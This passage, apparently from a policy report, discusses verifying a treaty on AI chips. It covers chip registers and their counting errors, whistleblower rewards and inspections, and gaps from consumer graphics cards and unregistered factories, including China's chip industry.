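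Tracking new chips also limits how many hidden ones investigators have to find. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, hidden sites can hold only chips that existed when the agreement began, so the number to find doesn't grow with each shipment. Old chips normally lose their value as better ones appear, but a treaty that held back new hardware would keep them competitive, so hidden ones would remain a problem for longer.

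The accounts would have to be very accurate. A 1% error in a count of 20.2 million chips is 202,000 chips, enough for 20 hidden sites of 10,000 each. Errors of that size are likely in the records of chips sold before the agreement, many of which have passed through resellers. Rahman therefore recommends combining registers with rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. An operation spread over many sites needs many people to install and repair its machines, and any of them could report it.

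This system would still not cover two groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis, but most of the machines in the training run that Avraham and colleagues describe used such cards. That run took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. This is far below the draft treaty's ceiling but above the level at which the treaty requires developers to report a run in advance.

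The other group would come from factories outside the register. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory couldn't make frontier chips today or in the next few years, because the plants are too large and complex. But China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and tracking that industry's output would require the Chinese government to admit inspectors to chip factories as well as data centres.
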